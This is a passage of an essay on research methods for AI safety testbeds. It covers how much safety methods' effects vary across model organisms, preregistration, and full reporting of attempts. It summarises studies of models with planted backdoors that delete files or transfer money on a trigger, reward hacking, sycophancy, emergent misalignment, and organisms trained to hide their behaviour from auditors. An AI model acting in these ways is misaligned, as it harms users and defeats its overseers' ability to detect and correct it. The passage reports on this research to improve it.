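Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 36 points for 14 organisms because it allows for the worst possible distribution. If effects follow a bell curve with τ at 25 points, the margin falls to about 15 points. The 36-point margin applies only to a single planned test. If a team reused the same 14 organisms through the one-bit ladder, with 50 queries and seven improvements, the margin at the seventh improvement would be 89 points. Reducing the single-test Hoeffding margin to 5 points would take about 740 organisms.

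### How much removal varies between organisms

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides enough data for a rough estimate of τ. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts. Africa and Mani tried seven versions of it on 108 organisms with four kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, they used five smaller base models with five seeds each, and two 70B models with one seed each.

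Two versions had large effects on the smaller models. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue that invites misbehaviour. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activity to stay the same with or without the cue. The table gives the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points.

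| Misbehaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on spurious correlations | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani found that ACT produced a 55-point reduction on reward hacking, with a reduction in all 20 runs, but made the model worse on sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. If they had tested only reward hacking, they could have reported the consistent reduction without discovering the failure on sycophancy.

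The standard deviation across the four kinds, τ, is 33 points for ACT and 24 for BCT, which is the basis for the value of 25. Four kinds are too few to estimate τ precisely, and the 95% interval for BCT runs from about 14 to 90 points. The value of τ also varies by method. It is only 3 points for a version that trains the model on whichever of its own answers it was most confident in, because that version had little effect on any organism.

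Some of the improvement may come from damage to the models. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety.

Results also differed between base models, even for the same kind of misbehaviour. The five other versions raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned edition of the same model. They reduced reward hacking in most runs on smaller models but raised it in all ten runs on the 70B models, by an average of 23 points. Those ten runs used two base models with one seed each, so they are closer to two observations than ten. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only two of 12 models became reliably misaligned on insecure code, which also suggests that the base model matters.

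Africa and Mani's significance tests treat each run as a separate data point. Across all seven versions, 131 of 174 runs increased sycophancy, with a reported p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. But the runs use only seven base models and one set of about 20 training examples, all on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The p-value is therefore strong evidence about organisms made from those examples, but much weaker evidence about sycophancy in general.

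Effects can vary just as much within one kind of misbehaviour on a single base model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it delete files or transfer money when a trigger appeared. They then installed a second backdoor to try to overwrite the first. Over 115 pairings, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest persisted, survived in part, or began to set off the second backdoor's response. Counting only erasure as success, τ is about 50 points, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. Some of that variation comes from the method, because the second backdoor varied too.

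The original backdoor never persisted unchanged when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't arrange such a match. However, the full procedure then trains the model to ignore the second trigger, which removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. A method that works on almost every organism has a small τ, so a handful of organisms is enough to show that it works. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors at once, the overwriting step alone erased only 36% of them.

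### How the recipe changes the result

Studies of detection tools isolate the effect of the training recipe better, because researchers have planted the same behaviour in several ways. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, each habit was about equally strong under every method. They then tried to identify each habit with four tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity.

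The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms, but 16.3% of the time in organisms that had learned the same habit by imitating another organism's answers. The ranking of the seven training methods also changed from habit to habit, so a correction derived from one habit would not apply to another.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this on only one habit. A team that trained one recipe with several seeds would therefore have gotten similar results and reported a narrow interval, without learning how much the recipe mattered. Szablewski and colleagues advise against treating one organism's result as meaningful by itself.

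*AuditBench* shows a similar spread in larger models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent with various tools identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest combination, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with no extra tool.

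The 56 models cover 14 behaviours and four recipes, so they count as 14 units for a claim about new behaviours and four for a claim about new recipes. The team used 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, to develop its tools, which left only eight behaviours unseen during development. The main results all come from one base model.

Part of the variation comes from damage that researchers do to a model while planting the behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used preference optimisation to rebuild 80 published organisms that had been trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Relative to the base model, the published versions scored 86% for chat quality and 47% for how natural their written reasoning looked, and rebuilding them raised both scores. The organisms that regained the most general ability also tended to become easier to read with one of the tools.

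Damage to an organism may not always push results the same way, which would make it hard for a reader to adjust for. Wang and colleagues found correlations in opposite directions in part of a new set of 163 organisms with planted medical biases. Among organisms biased by a patient's gender, a tool that reads internal activity revealed less about those with better chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among those biased by race, it revealed more about those with better medical accuracy (0.49). These are only correlations, so damage may not be the cause.

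Some organisms closely resemble each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared how training had shifted the internal activity of three published emergent-misalignment organisms. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how closely their directions align, against 0.11 for comparable random changes. A method that acts on this shared direction may well work on all three, so τ within the family could be small. But as evidence for a claim about other kinds of misbehaviour, the three would count as little more than one organism.

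### What happened to defences against backdoors

Research on backdoors in image classifiers is older than research on misalignment testbeds, so there is more evidence of what happens when a field relies on a few testbeds. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which is much harder. The survey concludes that 73% used only the two small datasets, but it also found that most papers used three datasets, so it is safer to claim only that 73% used at least one of the two.

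Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments of their own, with 15 defences, five attacks and four types of classifier. On MNIST, one of the best defences kept accuracy near 99% while attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but it failed completely on ImageNet-1K. Only one defence brought the attack success rate close to zero on ImageNet-1K without ruining the classifier. They used each defence's default settings, and they accept that this probably underestimated several of the defences.

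The attack success rate also varied widely across seeds for more than half of the defences when one experiment was repeated ten times. We therefore can't assume that training runs elsewhere will agree as closely as Szablewski and colleagues' did.

### Whether organisms are too unlike real models

A critic could accept all of this arithmetic and still think that a statistical discount is the wrong remedy. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

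1. A discount estimates what would happen if a team repeated its study on fresh draws from the same population.
2. Organisms are not draws from the population of models that become misaligned without anyone intending it.
3. The difference between the two populations is therefore a bias, which no number of prompts, seeds or organisms will reduce.
4. This bias may be larger than anything the discount corrects.
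5. So a discounted figure is a careful answer to the wrong question, and researchers should build better organisms instead.

The first premise is true by the definition of a standard error, and good evidence supports the second. Researchers keep the organisms they manage to build. For example, Africa and Mani left out runs in which training failed to produce misbehaviour, and dropped a fifth kind because they couldn't produce it reliably. Organisms can also carry obvious traces of how they were made. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 responses from a group of *AuditBench* organisms trained on invented documents, and 15.2% of the responses mentioned the fictional AI system or company from those documents. In a sample of these cases, 41% of the prompts had nothing to do with AI. The affected organisms were built on Qwen, and one of the benchmark's developers replied that its core results all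 came from the Llama versions.

The third premise is only partly right. Arcadia Alignment describes building an organism as deliberately sampling from the class of models with some property, where each choice of base model, data or training method helps determine which model results. If researchers vary those choices widely, τ measures how sensitive a safety method is to them. A model that became misaligned by accident also results from such choices, so τ gives an idea of how differently that model might respond to the method.

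Predicting the effect on one new organism requires a wider interval than estimating the average effect. If effects are measured perfectly and follow a bell curve, the 95% interval from J organisms has a half-width of t × τ × √(1 + 1/J), where τ is the standard deviation of effects across organisms and t is 2.26 for ten organisms. With ten organisms and τ at 25 points, the interval extends 59 points either side of the estimate, compared with 18 for the average effect. Adding more organisms can't narrow it below 49 points either side, because the next organism will still differ from the average.

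τ does not reflect anything that all the organisms share. Suppose they share an artificial feature that makes a method look b points better than it would on a real model. Every measured effect then rises by b, and the differences between organisms stay the same. The average estimates μ + b, and nothing in the data separates μ from b.

The leaked training documents are an example. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, a group of independent researchers described a tool they made that finds leaked material by looking for text an organism produces more readily than a normal model would. An AI auditor with this tool identified 73% of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, more than with any other tool tested so far. But the researchers expect no such leakage from a model that had become deceptive on its own, so the tool's success on many organisms would not carry over to such a model.

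Building an organism without the shared feature turns part of b into τ. Szablewski and colleagues did this when they added organisms that had learned by imitation, and the oracles' accuracy fell by more than half. Better organisms complement statistical discounts but don't replace them, because each new organism gives teams another result to choose from. Nearly all organisms also still share some features, most importantly that someone planted the behaviour and knows what to test for.

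The bias may not be as large as the fourth premise suggests, depending on the claim. For worst-case organisms, as *Three types of model organism* describes them, the bias should make a method look worse than it is, which is the safe direction. But Abad and colleagues found that a defence that copes with difficult attacks may still fail on easy ones, which is a reason not to rely on this. One defence they tested let one of the oldest and simplest attacks succeed 93.8% of the time.

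The objection doesn't apply to narrower claims. *on model organisms 1* distinguishes between studying a production model, a particular intervention, and a property such as deceptiveness. If the claim is that a certain kind of fine-tuning suppresses a certain kind of planted backdoor, organisms with that kind of backdoor are the relevant population, and a discount based on several of them is appropriate. For a claim about misalignment that nobody planted, the reader also has to judge b, which can't be determined from any published value of τ.

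## Preregistering tests of safety methods

Corrections made after publication depend on guesses about how much selection took place. A team can replace some of those guesses with a record by preregistering its test, which means fixing the hypotheses, methods and analysis in a time-stamped document before anyone can see the results. Teams usually file this document with an independent registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, so that they can't edit it later.

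A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. Pick, Takola and colleagues describe the process in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. A team sends a journal its introduction and methods before collecting any data, and reviewers can ask for changes to the design. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the team follows the plan. Reviewers later check the finished paper against it.

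Preregistration limits researcher degrees of freedom, because readers can compare the paper with the plan and see if the team switched to a more favorable metric. It also sets the number of tests in advance, so readers know how many comparisons to correct for. But it does little about publication bias, since a team can register a study, find no effect and never write it up. A registered report also addresses publication bias, because the journal accepts the paper before anyone knows the result.

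Neither practice forbids a search beforehand, because a single registered test of the winning variant on fresh prompts has no selection inflation.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers had to declare the main outcomes of the later trials in advance. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) cites the study as evidence that registries have somewhat reduced publication bias. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as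 better standard treatment, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit.

The best-known evidence on registered reports comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. If publication bias alone explained this gap, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones. Andrews and Kasy estimated a similar ratio from replications in experimental economics and psychology. Some of the gap may instead exist because researchers save their riskier hypotheses for a format that guarantees publication.

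The evidence for preregistration is weaker when a journal hasn't promised to publish the results. Pick and colleagues found only one study that examined this kind of preregistration separately from registered reports. In that study, preregistered and ordinary psychology studies had almost the same share of positive results. The average effect size was 0.29 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in ordinary ones, but Pick and colleagues don't count this difference as evidence that preregistration helped.

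One likely reason is that teams depart from their plans without telling readers. Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered psychology studies in 2021 and found that only one reported all its deviations. Maziarz also cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out some of their registered hypotheses.

Many plans are also too vague to constrain anyone. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues (2011), leaving just five common choices open raised the rate of false successes from 5% to over 60%. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 16,000 test results in economics and found less p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) only where the registration included a detailed analysis plan. Even careful teams can write a plan without recognising some of the decisions they will have to make, as observers of a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands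 saw.

Some deviations from a registered plan are unavoidable, so readers need to see what difference they made. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in language models' medical answers, includes a table comparing each registered test with the one the researchers ran. For one hypothesis, they had planned to exclude empty answers but instead gave those from GPT-5.2 a harm score of 4. They disclose that under the registered rules, five of the six models pass the test, but GPT-5.2 does not reach significance (p = 0.08).

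### When the model already exists

A researcher can run a test on a language model, see it succeed and then register it, because the model is available at any hour and a test may take seconds and cost pennies. Anyone who has downloaded a public model organism can do this. By contrast, a psychologist who registers a plan in March and recruits volunteers in April can't have seen the results before registering.

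Researchers also have many possible setups and analyses to search through. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) measured anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, in nine language models under 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Depending on the combination, the effect was absent, reversed or stronger than is typical in people.

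The problem doesn't arise when the outcome hasn't happened yet. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways once the public was using it. They registered the forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from an improved method. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the forecasts against.

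Williams and colleagues report the results at all three stages. They hypothesized that their forecasts would beat those based on deliberately difficult prompts. The p-value was 0.13 at first, 0.006 after the update and 0.047 after the corrections, and they advise against calling the final result confirmatory. They also hypothesized that their forecasts would beat assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but the results did not support this at any stage.

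Most tests of safety methods don't involve forecasts of public use. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another way to ensure that the results don't exist yet. Researchers use current models to settle their procedure, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

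They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether 100 scientific reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, were AI-written. In the other, the models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. There were 100 pairs of days, and the second day was lower in about half of them. The researchers tested models from four companies using 11 configurations of prompt and settings. They counted a model and configuration as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

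On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed on the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed on the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Of seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on Grok. When a simulated cheat chose the most promising configuration to register, the protection was weaker but still blocked at least 60% of hacks. When the researchers added a real effect to the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a retest of the same model did.

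The blocking rates are less impressive when compared with the base rates. On the diaries, a configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, but 24% of all usable results reached 53%. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, so results often reach 53% by luck. Most of the diary hacks were probably luck, and new diaries might have blocked them as well as a new model did. On the reviews, hacks carried over 26% of the time against a base rate of 12%, which suggests that some configurations biased more than one model.

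A carry-over rate of 27% would also be far too high for a final test, because the 53% threshold is much easier to reach than the 59% required for statistical significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Only two of 184 usable diary results reached 59%, and neither configuration reached it again on the next model.

### Testing on organisms that nobody has built yet

For a removal claim, the equivalent of the next model is an organism that doesn't exist yet. New prompts would protect against lucky scores, but a team may also have tuned its method to quirks of the organisms it used. A suitable protocol would run as follows:

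1. The team finishes its method on existing organisms and freezes the code, settings and training data. It registers a hash of the files, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them.
2. It registers a rule for which future organisms count, such as the next eight from other teams that misbehave on at least 20% of prompts before treatment.
3. It applies the frozen method once to each organism.
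4. It reports every result, including any organism on which the method failed to run.

Testing a method on one new organism is not enough. Suppose, as before, that a method's true effects have a standard deviation of 25 points between organisms, and that the team scores 200 answers before treatment and 200 after. A method with an average effect of zero would still show a significant improvement on a new organism about 36% of the time. Requiring a significant improvement on each of three organisms would cut that rate to about 5%, but a method that reduces misbehaviour by 30 points on average would then pass only half the time.

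Testing the average effect across organisms is better. With eight organisms, a test at the 5% level would detect an average reduction of 30 points about 80% of the time. Detecting an average reduction of 20 points equally often would take 15 organisms.

The main drawback is having to wait for new organisms. The median wait for a new model in Thomas and colleagues' study was 10.3 days, but eight suitable organisms could take many months to appear. Two teams could shorten the wait by building organisms for each other, with neither knowing the other's methods or recipes. Some of these builds would fail. Africa and Mani planned an organism that would pick up a preference by training on another model's output, but fewer than 20% of 25 runs produced a measurable preference. The registration therefore needs a rule for failed builds that doesn't depend on how well the safety method works.

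New model organisms may also be too similar to the old ones. If the builders reuse a familiar dataset and training method, the test covers only that combination, so the eligibility rule should require several. Even then, preregistration can't reveal a bias that all the organisms share.

A team could also register ten methods privately and report only the one that passed. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that the OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. These measures make unreported failures easier to find, but someone still has to look for them.

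### What a removal study should fix in advance

Vaccaro lists the choices open to researchers who experiment on AI agents, from selecting a model to deciding which results to report. The table adapts that list to removal studies.

| Choice | What to fix before the test |
|---|---|
| Organisms | Eligible base models and recipes, number of organisms and seeds, lowest acceptable misbehaviour rate before treatment, rule for failed builds |
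| Method | Code, training data, settings, length of training, rule for choosing which saved version to test |
| Environment | System prompt, tools, memory, sampling settings, limit on answer length |
| Prompts | Exact wording or the procedure for writing them, number of prompts, share that contain the trigger or resemble the training data |
| Controls | Untreated organism scored on the same prompts, and one given the same amount of neutral training |
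| Scoring | Version and instructions of the grading model, cut-offs, treatment of refusals and of empty or incoherent answers |
| Analysis | Main outcome, smallest reduction that counts as success, largest acceptable loss of ability, unit of replication, statistical test |
| Reporting | Commitment to report every organism, seed and deviation, plus the number of methods and settings tried during development |

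The choice of base model is easy to overlook. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes trying to produce emergent misalignment by training on insecure code. The effect was weak in the small Qwen3-4B, so the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B for the main experiments and put results for Qwen3-8B in an appendix. They disclose this, and it makes sense to test a remedy on a model that misbehaves. But a team that can choose its model after seeing some results could also choose one that responds well to its method. A preregistration could specify the minimum misbehaviour rate a model must show and the order in which the team will try other models.

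The team should also define "removal" in advance, because misbehaviour can return after more training, as it did in the pirate experiment. The registration should state whether the team will retrain the treated organism, on what data, and how much misbehaviour may return before the claim of removal fails.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Readers of a removal study could use that count to discount the scores from development. The template also allows plans with several stages, provided the team writes the decision rules beforehand. For example, a team could commit to doubling the number of prompts if the misbehaviour rate before treatment is below 30%.

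### A backdoor study that reported its failed predictions

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, studied defences that remove backdoors from image classifiers. Leaderboards report how much accuracy a classifier loses when a defence removes its backdoor. To find out how much any model would lose, Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to matching classifiers without a working backdoor. (A tare is the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts.)

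Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark. For three of its 16 attacks, a configuration setting kept the learning rate from falling during training, and the resulting classifiers were unusually inaccurate. Defences that involve further training therefore appeared to improve accuracy. They registered the prediction that changing the setting would reverse this effect, and it did. Correcting the setting for the WaNet attack turned an average accuracy gain of 1.84 points on the backdoor-free classifiers into a loss of 0.78. Introducing the flaw into the BadNets attack turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

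The study has 25 registrations. The scorecard for its work on training schedules gives a probability for each of 90 predictions, of which 52 held, 37 failed and one held in part. The probabilities add up to about 60 expected successes, so the team was slightly overconfident. But the team also counted a prediction as failed when its test became impossible. For example, all four predictions about lower doses of poisoned data failed, partly because the backdoors often didn't take hold at the lowest dose.

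One failed prediction concerned selection on test data. A defence called ANP disables parts of a network, and BackdoorBench chooses how many by finding the setting with the lowest attack success on the test set, which a real defender couldn't do. Xu and colleagues predicted that a more realistic rule would change ANP's accuracy loss on the backdoor-free BadNets classifiers by less than one point, but the loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

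*Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how self-modifying AI agents lose safeguards, has a similar record, with 113 of 177 registered predictions holding. The researchers froze and hashed their predictions before each round, although they wrote two amendments after seeing related outcomes. A record with this many failures is more believable than a perfect score, because a team that invented its predictions afterwards would have little reason to include failed ones.

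Xu and colleagues used no outside registry, which weakens the evidence that they wrote their predictions before running their experiments. They kept the files themselves and offer them on request. They wrote some of the files only seconds or minutes before the runs began, and the times typed in two files are 1 and 12 minutes earlier than when those files were actually created. For some experiments, they already knew half the results when they registered their predictions.

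They also disclose six decisions made after data existed. In one, they excluded a run in which the defence had ruined the classifier, using a rule they wrote after seeing that run. The exclusion lowered the average penalty in that comparison from 10.67 points to 2.41. An outside registry would have settled the question of timing with almost no effort, but readers would still have had to judge whether the exclusion was justified.

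### Objections to preregistration

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because nothing else discourages a researcher from trying hundreds of versions. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, who wrote of experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because it lets others repeat the version that worked without showing them the versions that came before it.

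Only the final test needs a preregistered plan, which addresses the more serious worry that preregistration could discourage exploration. Much research on model organisms is exploratory, and nobody can write a detailed plan for a phenomenon they haven't found yet. A team can explore freely, publish what it finds as exploratory, and register a test of the one claim it wants others to rely on. Chen and colleagues similarly separated search from testing when they did not use the Petri audit to select methods.

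The delay is a more serious objection, because AI agents can now search through 150 methods in two days, and a method could be out of date before eight new organisms are built. A team in a hurry could register a test on fresh prompts and new seeds of existing organisms, and limit its claim to those kinds of organisms. Testing on eight new organisms also takes more computing time, so it makes most sense for methods that a developer plans to use on real models.

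Maziarz argues that even perfect plans won't fix a field in which results depend on small details of design. Journals reward novelty, so teams will choose designs that are likely to contradict earlier work and then register them, a practice he calls "pre-hacking". This would produce a literature of well-conducted studies that disagree. It could easily happen on testbeds, because the same method can help on one organism and do harm on another. A team could learn from pilot runs which organism suits its argument and register only that one. A plan that merely names the organism would still allow this, but letting other teams supply the organisms under a fixed rule would prevent it.

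A conference that required registration might lose papers to one that didn't. Venues could avoid this by encouraging registration instead, and readers can reward it too. In the earlier example, bias cut the chance that a reported success is real from 80% to 39%. A team that registers its test and keeps to the plan can reasonably ask readers to use a figure near 80%. If readers discount unregistered results accordingly, a team with a method that works has a reason to register wherever it publishes.

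## Requiring researchers to report every attempt

Preregistration constrains a team's final test but leaves most of the search before it unrecorded. If teams had to report every attempt, readers would know how large that search was. The total alone would be of little use, though, because how far to discount a result depends on what the team did with its attempts.

### What a count has to contain

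Suppose a team tries 12 useless methods on an organism that misbehaves on 20% of prompts. It trains each method with five seeds and scores every model on its own set of 400 prompts. As before, a single score has a standard error of 3.6 points once seed variation is included, and an average over five seeds has one of 1.6 points. The team could truthfully report 60 training runs in all of these cases:

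| Result the team reports | Number of scores it chose from | Standard error, in points | Expected inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-seed average of a method named in advance | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Best five-seed average | 12 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Best seed of a method named in advance | 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Best single run | 60 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The report therefore has to give the number of methods, settings and seeds the team tried, and which scores it chose its result from. The second detail matters because running more seeds makes a result more reliable if the team averages them, but inflates it if the team picks the best one.

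The requirement also covers organisms, including any that the team dropped. If a method's effect varies between organisms with a standard deviation of 25 points, reporting only the better of two organisms overstates the method's effect by about 14 points on average. Metrics should be reported too, because a team that grades the same answers in three ways has three chances of a good result, although the three scores will be closely correlated.

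Readers also need to know the stopping rule. Suppose a team checks its p-value after each of five equal batches of prompts and stops as soon as the value falls below 0.05. It will declare a useless method a success about 14% of the time, roughly as often as if it had run three independent tests. Readers could not detect this from a report that gives only the final number of prompts.

### Debugging runs, dropped ideas and other teams' failures

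A run counts as an attempt if the team saw its score and would have used it had it been good. This test settles most doubtful cases.

A debugging run that crashes before producing a score doesn't count as an attempt. Another run might finish with misbehaviour still at 20%, leading the team to check its code and find that it loaded the wrong training data. That run counts if a score of 10% would not have prompted the same check, because the team had two chances of a good result. A team can leave out faulty runs if it checks every run for the same faults before looking at the score.

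An idea that a team rejects within an hour, without scoring it, doesn't count either. Suppose instead that the team spends an hour on each of ten useless ideas, scores each on 20 prompts and keeps the best. That idea will look about 13 points better than it is. If the team then retrains the model and scores it on 400 fresh prompts, none of this inflation remains. Adding the original 20 answers to the 400 would bring back about 0.6 points. The nine dropped ideas still help readers judge what share of the team's ideas work, which is the prior in Ioannidis's formula.

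A team's count of attempts should leave out other teams' failures on the same organism, because the team didn't choose its result from their scores. Those failures do matter to a reader who compares all the published methods for an organism and adopts the best one. A team can't report failures it never heard about, so someone else has to collect them, and the group that released the organism is the natural choice.

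### Compulsory reporting of clinical trials

Medicine already has a legal duty to report results. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a law firm's summary of the US rules, explains that a 2007 act requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The results are usually due within a year of the trial's primary completion date and must include primary and secondary outcomes and adverse events. Sponsors who haven't complied 30 days after a formal notice can be fined $10,000 a day.

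Many sponsors don't comply. The FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rules had no results on the registry. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Between 2013 and spring 2026, according to McDermott, it sent 232 preliminary notices and only eight formal ones, and it fined nobody. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more letters in October. Formal notices seem to get a reaction, since the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists a response letter for each of the six sent from 2021 to 2024.

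Economists have a registry too, run by the American Economic Association, which has no power to fine researchers. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Publication Patterns in Economics*, looked for the results of 230 studies registered there in 2015 and 2016. Eight to nine years later, 81% of the studies had led to a paper or report. That is higher than the roughly 70% of trials with results on the US registry, although the economists had longer and could publish anywhere.

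The economics papers were far from complete, however. On average, 58% of a study's registered hypotheses had no available result, and 49% had none even when the study had produced a paper. For nearly a third of the hypotheses missing from those papers, the paper covered both the treatment and the outcome but left out the registered comparison. Researchers could easily satisfy a rule that required only some result, so those running removal studies should have to report every registered comparison.

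Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Null results made up 70% of the available results in unpublished papers, 64% in most journals and 52% in the top five journals. The differences are at most about one and a half standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

The trial rules leave out the stage that matters most for selection inflation. They exempt Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, and they don't cover the compounds that a company discards in the laboratory. The testbed equivalent of a registered trial is the planned final test of a method. A registry of final tests would reduce publication bias between teams, but it would omit the 150 variants that one team tried before its test.

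### A proposed code for alignment research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles. One would require researchers to report all their results, including null and negative ones, and to keep logs that reveal any later alteration.

Assessors score each principle from 0 to 2, using only the paper, its appendices and any material it links to. On selective reporting, a paper scores 0 if it omits negative results and doesn't discuss its limitations. It scores 1 if it notes some limitations but doesn't commit to full reporting. To score 2, it must report failures alongside successes, give enough detail for others to challenge the results, and either use main outcomes fixed in advance or explain why they were chosen afterwards. If the evidence is unclear, the assessor gives the lower score.

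A paper could score 2 and still leave readers unable to calculate a discount, because the rubric doesn't require teams to report how many attempts they made or which results they chose from. A team might describe three instructive failures and omit the other 147. The rubric also calls for tamper-evident records only when claims are used to justify deployment or governance decisions.

In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers against simpler yes-or-no markers. One paper had complete reporting (95% interval 1.8% to 40.4%), and none cited independent verification of its central claim (95% interval 0% to 27.8%). Nine discussed their limitations substantively. Navaie was the only coder, and the intervals don't account for coding errors. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

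Navaie argues that the upper limit of 27.8% shows that independent verification isn't common. But a paper can cite only checks done before it was published, so this marker misses any later replication. The finding on complete reporting doesn't have that problem, but it rests on one paper out of ten.

A separate audit supports the same conclusion. All eight influential papers it covered, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report, scored 0 on the reporting principle. But Navaie picked the papers by hand, and a second coder scored only three of them. The principle also covers conflicts of interest and the correction of errors, so the zeros can't be attributed to missing null results alone.

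### A registry of safety experiments

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry where researchers would file their plans in advance, linked to a journal that would publish the results whatever they were. This could save teams from repeating each other's failures, but Scher concludes that it doesn't seem like a very good idea, given its costs and chance of success. Most of Scher's reasons apply to any reporting requirement.

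A failed experiment is almost no evidence against a method if the team was incompetent. The registry would therefore need reviewers to keep out poor work, and they might have better uses for their time. Teams could reduce that burden by including a positive control, in which they also apply a method known to work on the model organism and show that they can reproduce its effect. But competence hardly matters for counting attempts. A useless method still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing a test at the 5% level when a team applies it badly, so the attempt belongs in the count even if its failure is uninformative.

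Some results are hazardous to publish, and omitting them could leave an obvious gap that leads novices to them. Scher suspects that this objection is too broad, since it would count against any clear picture of the field. Under Navaie's code, a committee that includes outsiders would decide what to withhold, and would publish the categories of material and a date for reconsidering. People could then challenge the decision, but the gap would still be visible. A count reveals less and still lets readers calculate the discount, for example if a team states that it tried 40 variants and is withholding the details of three.

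Writing up failures also takes time and earns little credit. Scher suggests small grants for this work and public encouragement from respected researchers. But one line per attempt is enough to set a discount if it gives the method, settings, seed, model organism, metric and score.

Outside checks would only partly answer the objection that private work would stay out of the registry. A company could let an outside body confirm how many attempts lay behind a published claim without revealing its methods. But if the company publishes nothing about a project, outsiders won't know there are attempts to count, and readers will still have to estimate the missing failures statistically.

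### When AI agents keep the records

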